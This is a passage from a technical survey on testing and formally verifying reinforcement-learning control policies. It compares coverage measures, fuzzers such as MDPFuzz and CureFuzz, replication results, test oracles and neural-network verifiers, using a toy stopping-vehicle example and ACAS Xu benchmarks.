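In the stopping example, a single start at 5 metres activates all four neurons, because 5 is greater than 0, 4, 4.01 and 4.02. The vehicle stops safely, so one passing test gives 100% neuron coverage of a policy that can crash. The same run would also meet a stricter criterion that required each of the spike's three neurons to be switched off as well as on, because the gap is 2.5 metres at the second step, which turns all three off.

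Covering every combination of active neurons would be more useful. Two of the combinations occur only when the gap is between 4 and 4.02 metres, and a tester who tried one random gap from each would have a 75% chance of seeing a crash. But finding those combinations is nearly as hard as finding the crash, and a network with $n$ such neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations.

In ordinary software, a line of code that has never run can hide a bug, and running it may expose the bug. The comparison fails for neural networks because the defect usually lies in how neurons combine on particular inputs, and all of those neurons may already have been active on harmless inputs.

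Experiments soon cast doubt on neuron coverage too. In a 2020 study by Trujillo and colleagues of two networks trained on Mountain Car, as described by He and colleagues, high coverage was not associated with high reward. A policy could also reach maximum coverage by exploring excessively, including through irrelevant actions. In a 2023 study of image classifiers by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, a measure of test-image diversity was better than neuron coverage at detecting faults and took less computing time.

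Neuron activity can still help identify failures. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) found that runs ending in a crash produced different activation patterns from normal runs. A detector trained on these patterns could rank a crashing run above a normal one at least 78% of the time. Recording only whether each neuron has ever been active discards most of this information.

A tester can instead measure coverage of states by dividing each quantity in the state into bins and counting how many cells of the resulting grid the tests visit. This becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. He et al. tried it on Cooperative Navigation, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. With 100 bins per quantity, the best of three methods covered about $10^{-18}$ of the cells. Testers can use such a figure to rank methods, but not to show that testing was thorough.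 Full coverage can also mislead, since the 101 evenly spaced starts in the stopping example visit every 10-centimetre cell and all pass.

Covering sequences of states distinguishes more runs than covering individual states. In the run from 4.003 metres, gaps of 4.003 and 0.80 metres are both ordinary, but going from one to the other is new because the gap normally halves. A tester can instead summarise each run by a few features of the policy's behaviour, such as where a spacecraft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling. Somebody has to choose the features, and runs that differ only in other ways will count as the same.

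### How MDPFuzz chooses and keeps tests

Pang and colleagues built MDPFuzz to cover sequences of states. It treats the policy as a black box and mutates only the starting state, because changing the scene during a run could produce a sequence that would never happen.

MDPFuzz picks seeds by their sensitivity, which measures how much the total reward $r$ changes when the start $s_0$ moves by a small random amount $\Delta$:

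$$E(s_0) = \frac{|r(s_0) - r(s_0 + \Delta)|}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

MDPFuzz picks each seed with probability proportional to its sensitivity. Suppose the stopping vehicle's reward is higher the closer it finishes to the wall, and $\Delta$ is a millimetre. The start at 4.003 metres is about 800 times as sensitive as one outside the bands. In a pool of 100 seeds with only this one near the spike, MDPFuzz would pick it 89% of the time.

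To decide whether a run is new, a fuzzer could compare it with every earlier run. Pang and colleagues found that this took almost a minute per test once the pool held 1,000 runs. MDPFuzz instead fits a statistical model to the earlier runs and calculates how densely they cover the area around the new one. For a run of $M$ states, the density is

$$p(s_0,\dots,s_{M-1}) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

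Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. Because the task is a Markov decision process, MDPFuzz needs to estimate only the densities of single states and of consecutive pairs. It models each density with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, which it updates as new runs arrive. This took a quarter of a second per test, regardless of how many runs were in the pool.

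If the mutated start causes a crash, MDPFuzz records it. Otherwise, it adds the start to the pool if the new run earned less reward than the run from the original start, or if the new run's density is below a threshold $\tau$. In an example from Pang and colleagues, $\tau$ is 0.01 and a new run has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps the start and updates its density model. The density around that run rises to 0.048, so later runs like it no longer count as new.

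Pang and colleagues tested five policies: two that drive cars in the CARLA simulator, one for ACAS Xu, one for Cooperative Navigation, and one for BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses steps, pits and stumps. In twelve hours of fuzzing, they found more than 80 crashing runs for each policy and 598 in total. They also reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes with the density calculation than without it.

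### What happened when others reran it

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) checked this result twice, first with the original code and then with their own.

The original code had several faults. For Cooperative Navigation, the pool stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The states changed as the runs went on, so the pool filled with final states. Mutating those tends to produce very short runs. The same program calculated a perturbed start to measure sensitivity but never ran the policy from it. For BipedalWalker, about 20% of the mutations left the test unchanged.

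The code also differed from the published method by capping each fraction in the density formula at 1 and updating the models with only some of each run's states. The version without density guidance existed only for BipedalWalker, and it still calculated the density without using it, which slowed it down.

Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the faults and added a proper version of the fuzzer without the density calculation for every task. This simpler fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. For most tasks, it ran as many tests in six hours as MDPFuzz did in twelve. When they left at least one of the Cooperative Navigation faults in place, MDPFuzz found more failures in that task, as in the original paper. This suggests that the faults were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

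For the second check, Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote the fuzzers from scratch, following the published algorithm, and added random testing as a baseline. They also added Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, a grid world in which the policy picks up and delivers passengers, bringing the total to seven tasks. They gave each method 5,000 tests instead of a time limit, so slow calculations no longer put a method at a disadvantage. The version without density guidance still found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. Calculating the density more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulator is slow.

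Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks and tied with it on Lunar Lander. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the Lunar Lander policy's failures with four million evenly spaced tests and found dense clusters. They had expected mutation to exploit clusters like these, so the tie suggests a limitation of both fuzzers.

Trying three values of the threshold and 20 combinations of the other two settings didn't fix the density measure, so its failure probably wasn't due to a poor choice of settings. Nearly all the densities were either close to zero or enormous, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. Multiplying many fractions together tends to produce such extremes. If each of 100 fractions is 0.8, the product is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and if each is 1.25, it is about $5 \times 10^{9}$. A small, consistent error in the model can therefore determine whether a run counts as new.

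The simpler fuzzer still measured sensitivity and kept tests that lowered the reward. The replication is therefore evidence against this way of rewarding novelty, but another way might work.

### Curiosity

He and colleagues' fuzzer, CureFuzz, uses a cheaper measure of novelty, which they call curiosity. It relies on two small neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output for any state is arbitrary but fixed. CureFuzz trains the second network to reproduce the first one's output on every state it encounters. If the two outputs differ a lot, the second network has seen few similar states, so the state counts as new. With $T$ as the fixed network and $P$ as the trained one, the novelty of a state is

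$$\|T(s) - P(s)\|^2,$$

and the novelty of a run is the average over its states. The probability of picking a seed rises with its novelty, with the reward the policy failed to earn, and with how far a small change to the start moves the final state. The fuzzer keeps a passing test if its novelty exceeds a threshold or its reward is lower than that of the seed it came from.

The curiosity measure took at most about a hundredth of a second per test, and it seemed to help. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found 658 crashes in 12 hours, compared with 367 without the measure and 126 for MDPFuzz. Removing the measure reduced the count for all five policies in the study. However, He and colleagues didn't compare CureFuzz with random testing, so these figures don't show whether 658 is a good result.

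This measure scores each state separately, so it would miss the clue in the stopping example. Each gap in the run from 4.003 metres looks familiar on its own, and only the jump between two of them is unusual.

### Quality-diversity search

When a fuzzer finds a thousand versions of the same crash, the engineer learns little more than from the first. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore search for the worst run of each kind. Their method, quality-diversity search, comes from robotics, where researchers use it to find many different ways of doing a task well.

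MAP-Elites, one of the two algorithms they tried, describes the policy's behaviour by two features. For Lunar Lander, these are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The algorithm divides their possible values into a grid of 50 by 50 cells. It then mutates tests from the grid and runs the policy on each new one. The new test goes into the cell that matches the resulting behaviour if that cell is empty, or replaces the test already there if its reward is lower. A test with a fairly high reward therefore stays in the grid if no other test has produced similar behaviour, even if tests in other cells end in bad crashes.

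The other algorithm, novelty search, ignores the reward and favours tests whose behaviour is far from that of their nearest neighbours. The table shows how many more failures each method found than random testing after 5,000 tests, based on medians over 10 repetitions.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
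| BipedalWalker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, but neither algorithm was significantly better than random testing on the other two tasks. Even on Lunar Lander, failures were less varied by another measure, as the final states of the failing runs were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft landed in many different places but then slid into the same edge of the terrain. An engineer might count these as many failures or as one, depending on whether they would fix the landings or the edge.

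The choice of features also matters. With each of four pairs of features on BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing, by between 11.5% and 30%. Novelty search found from about 20% fewer to 90% more, depending on the pair.

These gains seem to come mostly after the search has found some failures to build on. On Lunar Lander, the two algorithms pulled ahead in the variety of failures they found only after about 2,000 tests. Lin and colleagues found that their quality-diversity tool took slightly longer than random testing to reach a first failure on the same task.

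### Five fuzzers and random testing

Most of these comparisons come from people testing their own methods. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five existing fuzzers with random testing on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA. They ran each method for 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated everything five times.

Besides MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, they included QDFuzz, a version of the quality-diversity method. G-Model trains a generative model on normal runs, then adjusts it to produce unusual tests. SeqDivFuzz saves time for more varied tests by stopping a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs.

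The table gives the averages for the two harder tasks, ± the standard deviation across the five repetitions. Kang and colleagues counted kinds of failure by grouping similar failing runs into clusters.

| Method | BipedalWalker: tests run | Crashes | Clusters | CARLA: crashes | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 359,301 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 ± 160 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 ± 7 | 6.2 |
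| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 ± 133 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 ± 18 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 ± 58 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 ± 52 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on each of the three tasks, but on Mountain Car it found only 2% more than random testing. On CARLA it averaged nearly twice as many crashes as random testing, but its average is uncertain by about 70 crashes either way because there were few repetitions and the results varied widely. On BipedalWalker and Mountain Car, random testing found more crashes than every fuzzer except MDPFuzz.

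A time limit favours methods that run many tests. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests crashed, compared with 3.3% of MDPFuzz's and 1.8% of random tests. If each test were slow or expensive, as on a real robot, QDFuzz would probably be the better choice.

This comparison doesn't show that the density measure works, because Kang and colleagues used an updated MDPFuzz. They did so because the replication had found that simpler rules often worked better. The updated version ran much faster, which suggests that it had changed a lot. On BipedalWalker, He and colleagues measured nearly a second of calculation per test for the original, on a different machine. At that rate it could have run at most about 45,000 tests in 12 hours, while the updated version ran 359,301. The difference in speed may also explain why MDPFuzz lost to CureFuzz in He and colleagues' experiments but beat it by a factor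 of 12 here. CureFuzz also stopped well before the 12-hour limit on BipedalWalker, because it discards seeds aggressively. It found exactly 1,000 crashes in every repetition, the same as its number of starting seeds, so it may have dropped each seed after one crash.

The crash counts are hard to interpret because Kang and colleagues count two crashes as unique if either their starting states or the resulting runs differ. By this definition, the stopping policy has infinitely many unique crashes, all caused by one spike.

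The number of clusters is closer to a count of failure modes, and it changes the ranking. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but its failing runs formed only two clusters, the lowest figure in the table and the minimum this kind of clustering can produce. On BipedalWalker, its failing runs formed 13 clusters, slightly fewer than random testing's. Varied tests didn't guarantee varied failures. SeqDivFuzz's failing starts on BipedalWalker formed eight clusters, the most of any method, but the runs they led to formed only two.

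Kang and colleagues also found that the methods had almost no failing starts in common, and they conclude that combining methods would reveal more kinds of failure. They may be right, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence, because two runs of the same method would hardly overlap either. Mazouni and colleagues describe a BipedalWalker test as a list of 15 obstacles, each of four possible types, so there are about a billion tests. If 1.8% of them cause a crash, two separate runs of random testing with about 8,000 crashes each would share only about three.

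A repair experiment gives better evidence that the methods find different failures. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on each method's crashes, then reran all six methods. Once the policy had trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found about 31% more. The policy's failure rate over 1,000 random starts went from 1.6% to 1.9%, a difference that could be chance. As with KataGo, success against the attack used in training did not carry over to others. Only training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the count for every method, by 2% to 80%, although SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes.

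They also trained classifiers to recognise runs about to end in a crash. A classifier trained on one method's crashes was at least 93% accurate on every other method's. This may not mean that the failures are alike, because the classifiers were given the last 25 steps before each crash and a random 25 steps from each passing run. They may have learned only to recognise a robot that is already falling.

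### Oracles when there is no clear crash

Fuzzers need an oracle that can automatically classify thousands of runs as passes or failures. A collision is easy to detect, but many other failures are not, and a tester may not know what a policy should have done.

Sometimes the tester can measure the outcome and set a threshold. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for episodes in which a team of agents shares its rewards unfairly. If agent $i$ of $N$ receives a total reward $x_i$, they calculate

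$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i x_i^2},$$

which is 1 when all the agents receive the same and $1/N$ when one agent receives everything. An episode counts as a failure when $J$ is at or below a chosen threshold. The oracle is precise, but how much inequality is acceptable remains a human judgement.

A metamorphic relation avoids judging single runs by specifying how the results of two related tests should compare. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write it as

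$$r_i(x, y) \implies r_o(P(x), P(y)),$$

where $P(x)$ is what the policy does on test $x$. If the inputs are related by $r_i$, the results must be related by $r_o$. For example, a landing spacecraft should use more thrust if the tester doubles gravity. A violation shows that the policy is wrong, provided the relation itself is right. A policy that satisfies the relation may still be wrong in other ways, and Gross and colleagues note that many relations are too trivial or too loose to reveal faults.

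A tester who could not detect collisions in the stopping example could require that a 3-millimetre change in the gap change the vehicle's move by no more than a centimetre. The vehicle advances 2 metres when the gap is 4 metres and 3.20 metres when it is 4.003, so this requirement exposes the spike, although neither run fails. Pang and colleagues avoided this kind of oracle because an odd decision often does no harm. In 1,000 simulated drives of 100 frames each, they forced the steering fully left or right at random moments. Doing this in a single frame never caused a collision, and doing it in half the frames caused one in only 11.5% of drives.

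Checking relations between outcomes gives fewer false alarms. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Eniser and colleagues that makes a task easier and checks whether a policy that solved the original still succeeds. Starting farther from a wall should make stopping easier, so a vehicle that stops safely from 4 metres but crashes from 4.01 must have a defect. The method also avoids impossible tests, because if the harder task was possible, the easier one must be too.

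A differential oracle compares the policy with a second one. DeepXplore runs several networks on the same input and reports any disagreement. For policies this again produces false alarms, since two good Go players may choose different moves and both win. Kang and colleagues instead compared outcomes, counting a crash only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same start, which proves that success was possible. Without a second policy's success, it is hard to check Lin and colleagues' requirement that some sequence of actions could have passed the test, especially in CARLA, where a test has 66 settings and many unstated constraints.

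For Mountain Car and BipedalWalker, the second policy never failed under random testing. For CARLA it failed 2.5% of the time, so the filter may have discarded some real failures along with the impossible tests. It probably discarded few of the random CARLA tests, because 6.6% crashed after filtering, close to the 7.2% failure rate Kang and colleagues measured beforehand. The filter might discard more tests from a guided search that concentrates on the hardest starts.

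Two policies can also share a weakness. The cyclic attack worked against several top Go programs, so a tester who used one of them to check KataGo's losses might have wrongly concluded that some came from unwinnable positions.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing directly measures how good a method is at finding failures, which none of the coverage measures do. The tester plants known faults in copies of the policy, called mutants. These mutations change the policy itself, unlike a fuzzer's, which change the test. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the method exposes.

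Suppose a tester takes the harmless rule "advance half the gap" and makes many copies, each with a spike that causes a crash when the start falls in a 1-centimetre band somewhere between 5 and 10 metres. The 101 evenly spaced starts have a 10% chance of exposing each copy, and 101 random starts have about the same chance. If the bands are 20 centimetres wide, even spacing exposes every copy and random testing exposes 87% of them.

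A tester who knew these scores would not be reassured when the real policy passed from all 101 starts, because that result would rule out a wide band but give almost no evidence about a narrow one. Neuron coverage would have been 100% in either case.

The score is informative only if the planted faults resemble real ones, and nobody knows in advance what a policy's real faults look like. A framework by Lu and colleagues, mentioned by He and colleagues, adapts mutation testing to deep reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 tool called μPRL that bases its planted faults on real ones. This makes the faults more realistic but limits them to kinds that people have already found.

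## Proving properties of a single decision

The methods described so far all run the policy and check what happens, so they cannot rule out failures on inputs they did not test. Formal verification works from the network's weights instead, which lets it cover infinitely many inputs at once. Its best-developed tools check one decision at a time and do not account for what the environment does next.

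### A question about every input

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a set $X$ of allowed inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. The question is whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output:

$$\exists\, x \in X \ \text{ such that }\ f(x) \in Y\,?$$

Logicians call this a satisfiability problem. Any such $x$ is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds for every input in $X$.

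$X$ is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that steers by laser distance readings and can go forward, left or right. $X$ contains the readings for an obstacle straight ahead, allowing for some sensor noise, and $Y$ contains every output that ranks "forward" highest. An attacker who alters observations looks for one small change that makes the robot drive forward, while a proof shows that no change within the limits can make it do so.

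In the stopping example, the natural property is that the vehicle never advances further than the gap ($u(x) \le x$). This property compares an output with an input, so we define $f(x) = x - u(x)$, the gap after the move. $Y$ is then the negative numbers, and $X$ is the range from 0 to 10 metres.

### Exact solving

The function $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, usually called a ReLU, is either off, when it outputs 0, or on, when it outputs $z$. If a solver fixes every ReLU in a network as on or off, what remains is a linear function, which is easy to check. An exact solver can do this by giving each ReLU a switch $a$ that is 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, its output $h$ must satisfy

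$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le U a, \qquad h \le z - L(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. General-purpose software for mixed-integer programming can solve problems in this form.

With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ combinations. The three ReLUs that make up the spike in the stopping policy have eight combinations, but only four can occur, since a gap above 4.02 metres is also above 4 and 4.01. A network with 300 ReLUs has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Solvers can skip most of them, but they cannot always avoid exponential growth. The problem is NP-hard, a result Marzari and colleagues credit to *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues. A method that was fast on every network would therefore yield fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

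One member of that family is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of statements such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$" can all be true at once. A ReLU network can encode these statements. If each variable is 0 or 1, for example, $R(r - p - q)$ is 1 when the example statement is false and 0 when it is true. The expression $v - R(2v - 1)$ is positive for any $v$ strictly between 0 and 1, so a second output can exclude those values. A verifier that decides whether the network can produce a certain output therefore also solves the 3-SAT problem.

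However, the worst case may be rare in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each.

### Bounding the output

Bound propagation avoids listing cases. It starts from the limits on the inputs and works out limits on each later quantity in turn. In its simplest form, it treats every quantity as an interval. For gaps between 0 and 10 metres, the four terms of $u(x)$ lie in these ranges:

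| Term | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5x$ | 0 | 5 |
| $400R(x-4)$ | 0 | 2,400 |
| $-800R(x-4.01)$ | −4,792 | 0 |
| $400R(x-4.02)$ | 0 | 2,392 |
| Sum | −4,792 | 4,797 |

The vehicle therefore never advances more than 4,797 metres. This is correct but useless, since the true maximum is 6.005 metres. The bound is loose because it lets each term take its highest value independently. The second term reaches 2,400 only at a gap of 10 metres, and the third is 0 only at gaps up to 4.01 metres.

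If the range of possible outputs doesn't overlap $Y$, the property holds. If the whole range lies inside $Y$, every input in $X$ violates the property. Here only part of the range lies inside $Y$, so we can't tell from the bound whether the property holds.

Better methods keep track of how each quantity depends on $x$. When a ReLU could be on or off, they replace it with two straight lines, one below it and one above:

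$$\alpha z \ \le\ R(z)\ \le\ \frac{U(z - L)}{U - L}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line is also what the exact formulation gives if the switch $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1. In the stopping example, the second and fourth terms need the upper line and the third needs the lower one, because of its minus sign. The result is

$$u(x) \le 0.5x + 240x - 800\alpha(x - 4.01) + 239.2x = 479.7x - 800\alpha(x-4.01).$$

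With $\alpha = 0$, the largest value on [0, 10] is 4,797 again, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 3,208. The best $\alpha$ is about 0.6, which cancels the terms in $x$ and gives 1,924. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. Even the best slope leaves a bound far above 10 metres, so the verifier has to divide the problem.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits $X$ into pieces and computes new bounds for each. It sets aside the pieces that it can prove safe, and it splits the others again. In the stopping example, splitting at 4, 4.01 and 4.02 metres fixes every ReLU, so each piece is linear:

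| Gap before the move | Distance advanced, $u(x)$ | Gap after the move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | $0.5x$ | $0.5x$ | safe |
| 4 to 4.01 | $400.5x - 1600$ | $1600 - 399.5x$ | −1.995 at $x = 4.01$ |
| 4.01 to 4.02 | $1608 - 399.5x$ | $400.5x - 1608$ | −1.995 at $x = 4.01$ |
| 4.02 to 10 | $0.5x$ | $0.5x$ | safe |

The counterexample is $x = 4.01$. In the second row, the gap after the move is negative when $x > 1600/399.5$, or about 4.005. In the third row, it is negative when $x < 1608/400.5$, or about 4.015. The vehicle therefore advances too far only from gaps between about 4.005 and 4.015.

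Tracking how each term depends on $x$ matters even when every ReLU is on. Between 4.02 and 10 metres, the three spike terms cancel exactly, but interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, so it can't rule out the vehicle advancing 4,789 metres.

A verifier can find a failure without being told where to split the range. Suppose it repeatedly halves the remaining range, tests the midpoint and discards any half it can prove safe. It discards 5 to 10 metres first, then 0 to 2.5, then 2.5 to 3.75, and so on. The tenth midpoint is 4.0137 metres, where the vehicle crashes. Random testing would need about 1,000 tries on average to hit the same band. Unlike a search guided by a score, branch and bound discards a region only after proving that it contains no failure.

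Splitting the input ranges works less well as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 pieces, but halving each of 3,000 produces far too many to check. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off instead. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Bound propagation by itself is sound but not complete: the bound of 4,797 metres is correct, but it neither proves nor disproves the property. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete if it keeps splitting until every ReLU is fixed and then solves the linear pieces exactly.

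SobolBox, another tool in the competition, is not sound. It samples inputs, searches for outputs more extreme than those it has found, and declares the property proved if none of them violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". They mean only that the search found no violation, and they could be wrong if the output spikes in a narrow region that the search missed.

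### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case for verifiers is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. There is one network for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

Each network has five inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, its direction $\theta$, its heading $\psi$ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

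One of the ten standard properties says that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second,

$$X:\ 1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

$$Y:\ y_{\text{clear}} \le y_j \ \text{ for every other advisory } j.$$

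Katz and colleagues developed the Reluplex solver, tested it on these networks, and reported that it could handle networks ten times as large as earlier techniques could. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the solver to image networks, Reluplex avoids trying every combination by letting a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily. It does this by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints.

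Suppose Reluplex is searching for a gap at which the stopping vehicle advances too far. It might begin with a gap of 0, an output of 1 from the first spike ReLU and outputs of 0 from the other two. The vehicle would then advance 400 metres, so the linear constraints hold. But the first ReLU's input is −4, so its output should be 0. Raising the input to 1 would repair this, but the gap would then be 5 metres, which makes the other two outputs wrong. The solver continues making repairs, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if necessary. Often most ReLUs never need splitting.

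According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per check, and in 2026 three tools completed every check.

The property about approaching aircraft holds for 42 of the 45 networks, and the verifiers found counterexamples for the other three. Those three networks handle encounters in which the aircraft will remain vertically separated for a long time, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice. If so, the error is in the property rather than the networks.

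### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, and the organisers ran them on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consisted of one network, one property and one time limit. On each instance, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

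α,β-CROWN came first in the main track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances and Vibecheck solved 3,108. Both combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. A team at Stony Brook University developed Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

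The table shows the benchmarks most closely related to controllers. The counts of true and false properties come from a tool that solved every instance, and the time limits are totals for the whole benchmark. A dash marks a figure missing from the competition report.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Instances | True / false | Time limit | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
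| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 / 47 | 6.0 h | 3 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 / 6 | 0.3 h | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 / 12 | 0.6 h | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 / 1 | 15.0 h | 9 |
| Adaptive cruise control | – | – | 50 | 34 / 16 | 1.4 h | 1 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | – | – | 50 | 46 / 4 | 1.4 h | 1 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | – | – | 50 | 0 / 50 | 1.4 h | 4 |

The cersyve networks combine a control policy, a model of the system it controls and a learned safety certificate, a function meant to mark out a set of safe states. The certificate's properties must hold over the entire bounded state space, whereas most benchmarks cover only small regions. In LSNC-ReLU, the task is to determine whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. In LinearizeNN, it is to determine whether the output of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays close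 to a simple linear rule.

At least one tool solved every instance in each of these benchmarks. The adaptive cruise control figures are less certain, because two other tools submitted 17 counterexamples, which contradicts at least one of α,β-CROWN's 34 proofs. All the networks with known sizes are small, and none has more than six inputs. The LinearizeNN controller works from camera images, but a second network generates those images from four numbers, so a proof covers only the images that network can produce.

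Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within $X$ than on the number of parameters. The LSNC-ReLU network has only 275 parameters, yet the third-best tool solved just 9 of the 80 instances, although some tools may have had trouble with the problem's format. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change.

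Another benchmark tests this directly. It was made with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its ReLUs can switch. The rewritten networks include ACAS Xu networks and image classifiers. PyRAT had solved every ordinary ACAS Xu instance but solved only 78% of this benchmark, which also included some of the networks in their original form.

The results also show how much branching contributes. SuperSimple, a baseline entry, looks for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without branching. On ACAS Xu it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs, and on cersyve it found all six counterexamples but no proofs. Proving a property usually takes more work than finding a counterexample, because a proof has to cover all of $X$.

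The ACAS Xu benchmark is no longer hard enough to distinguish between the best verifiers. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on ACAS Xu and on policies for tasks such as Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other tasks bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

One counterexample doesn't tell an engineer how large the problem is. Some methods instead compute the whole set of inputs that lead to forbidden outputs:

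$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \in Y\}.$$

In the stopping example, $\Gamma$ is the interval (4.005, 4.015). If gaps are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 metres, the probability that the next move is a crash is the interval's width divided by 10, or 0.10%. This probability has no sampling error. The engineer also knows from the interval where to collect more training data or which gaps the vehicle should avoid.

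Exact methods can use branch and bound here too, but they have to continue after finding the first counterexample. Computing the set exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, where finding even one can be difficult. The answer may also consist of so many small pieces that it fills the computer's memory or becomes impossible to interpret.

Approximate maps take less computation than exact ones, but they may include safe inputs or miss unsafe ones. An outer map contains every unsafe input and possibly some safe ones, so every input outside it is proved safe. For the stopping policy, the range from 4.00 to 4.02 metres would be an outer map. An inner map contains only unsafe inputs but may miss some. The range from 4.006 to 4.014 metres would be an inner map covering 80% of the failures, and inputs outside it could be safe or unsafe.

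Probabilistic methods replace some of the guaranteed bounds with estimates from sampled inputs. The table shows a comparison by Marzari and colleagues on two aircraft tasks (VCAS and Dubins rejoin) and two standard control tasks. Each cell gives the share of the unsafe set that the method's map covers, and the time taken.

| Method | VCAS | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Dubins rejoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
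| Exact | 100%, 6,352 s | – | – | – |
| PREMAP | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 75.5%, 32 s | 75.1%, 85 s | 78.7%, 656 s |
| ε-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 85.0%, 260 s |
| RF-ProVe (probabilistic) | 90.5%, 0.3 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s | 75.6%, 59 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

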